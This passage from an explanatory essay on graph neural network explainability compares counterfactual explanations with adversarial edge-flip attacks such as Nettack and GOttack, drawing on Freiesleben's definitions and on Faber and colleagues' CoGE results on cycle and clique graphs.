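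For GNNs, this distinction depends on whether the edges help determine the true label. A new citation doesn't change what a Cora paper is about, so if the model classified the paper correctly, any edge flips that change its prediction make it wrong. Every counterfactual explanation of that prediction is therefore also an adversarial example if it is within the attacker's budget. In the loan example, the correct decision changes when Alice gains a fourth connection, so a model that then approves the loan is still correct.

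BA-Shapes is more like the loan example, because deleting an edge can break up the house that gives a node its label. Some of Nettack's deletions in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment may therefore have led the model to a correct new prediction. By Freiesleben's definition, those deletions would be counterfactuals but not attacks.

Freiesleben's other criterion is closeness to the original input. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. In his example, a rejected loan applicant sees an alternative application that would have succeeded. If it changes the applicant's gender in addition to what was needed for approval, the applicant may wrongly conclude that gender affected the decision. Unnecessary edges in an attack could mislead people in the same way. If GOttack adds five citations when two would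 be enough, presenting all five as an explanation makes three irrelevant papers look important.

For this reason, Freiesleben considers it safer to use explanation methods for attacks than attack methods for explanations. He is particularly doubtful about explanations that only follow a gradient towards another class, since nothing guarantees that they find the closest alternative. ATEX-CF partly meets this objection by removing unnecessary flips, but its result may still not be the closest, because each flip in a set of three can be necessary to that set even when a different pair would have been enough.

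Zhang and colleagues reply that counterfactuals are harder to find, and easier to make implausible, in a GNN than in the models Freiesleben considered. That doesn't weaken his definitions, which require only a model, a true label and a measure of distance. His definitions also don't conflict with the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who compared what particular methods produce, because two methods can return the same input even if the concepts behind them differ.

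In *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020) argued that explanations should rely only on graphs that resemble the training data, because otherwise an explanation "might blend with an adversarial attack". Their example is a model that detects cliques, groups of nodes that are all joined to one another. An explainer that deletes each edge in turn rated an edge outside any clique as the most important. Deleting that edge split the graph in two, and the model had been trained only on connected graphs, so its output for the split graph was probably unreliable.

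Their alternative, CoGE, compares a graph with real graphs from the dataset instead of deleting parts of it. It looks for the parts that make the graph similar to graphs with the same label and different from graphs with other labels. Faber and colleagues tested CoGE on synthetic graphs that contained either cycles or cliques, using a GCN with 99% accuracy. The table gives the share of the correct edges that each method found.

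| Method | Cycles | Cliques |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Deleting parts of the graph | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| CoGE | 0.78 | 0.99 |

On cycles, the gradient method did slightly worse than chance. But the test measures whether a method finds the cycle or clique, not whether it correctly describes the model. If deleting an edge changes the model's output by splitting the graph, an explanation that identifies this effect is accurate. Engineers can use it to find a weakness in the model, even if they learn little about cliques from it. Faber and colleagues' objection still holds for someone who wants to know why the model recognised a clique in an ordinary graph.

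However, realism doesn't define the difference between explanations and attacks. Freiesleben points out that attackers may also want realistic inputs, which are harder to notice. ATEX-CF treats realism as a matter of degree and penalises unusual changes to the network. On Cora, its explanations scored 0.75 for plausibility, compared with 0.10 for GOttack and 0.13 for Nettack. This comparison favours ATEX-CF because the score uses the penalties the method was built to minimise, and each extra flip usually adds to them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties don't rule out impossible changes, such as an old paper citing a newer one.

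ATEX-CF also replies to a 2021 paper in which Faber and others warned against judging explanations by planted patterns. It says that its method needs no such patterns because the evaluation rests partly on whether the model's prediction changes. That doesn't answer the earlier objection about realism, because an unrealistic graph can change the prediction too. Faber and colleagues' own solution, CoGE, would need some adaptation to work on Cora. CoGE compares whole graphs, and Cora is a single network, so one would have to compare a paper's altered neighbourhood with the neighbourhoods of other papers. Faber and colleagues left node classification for future work.
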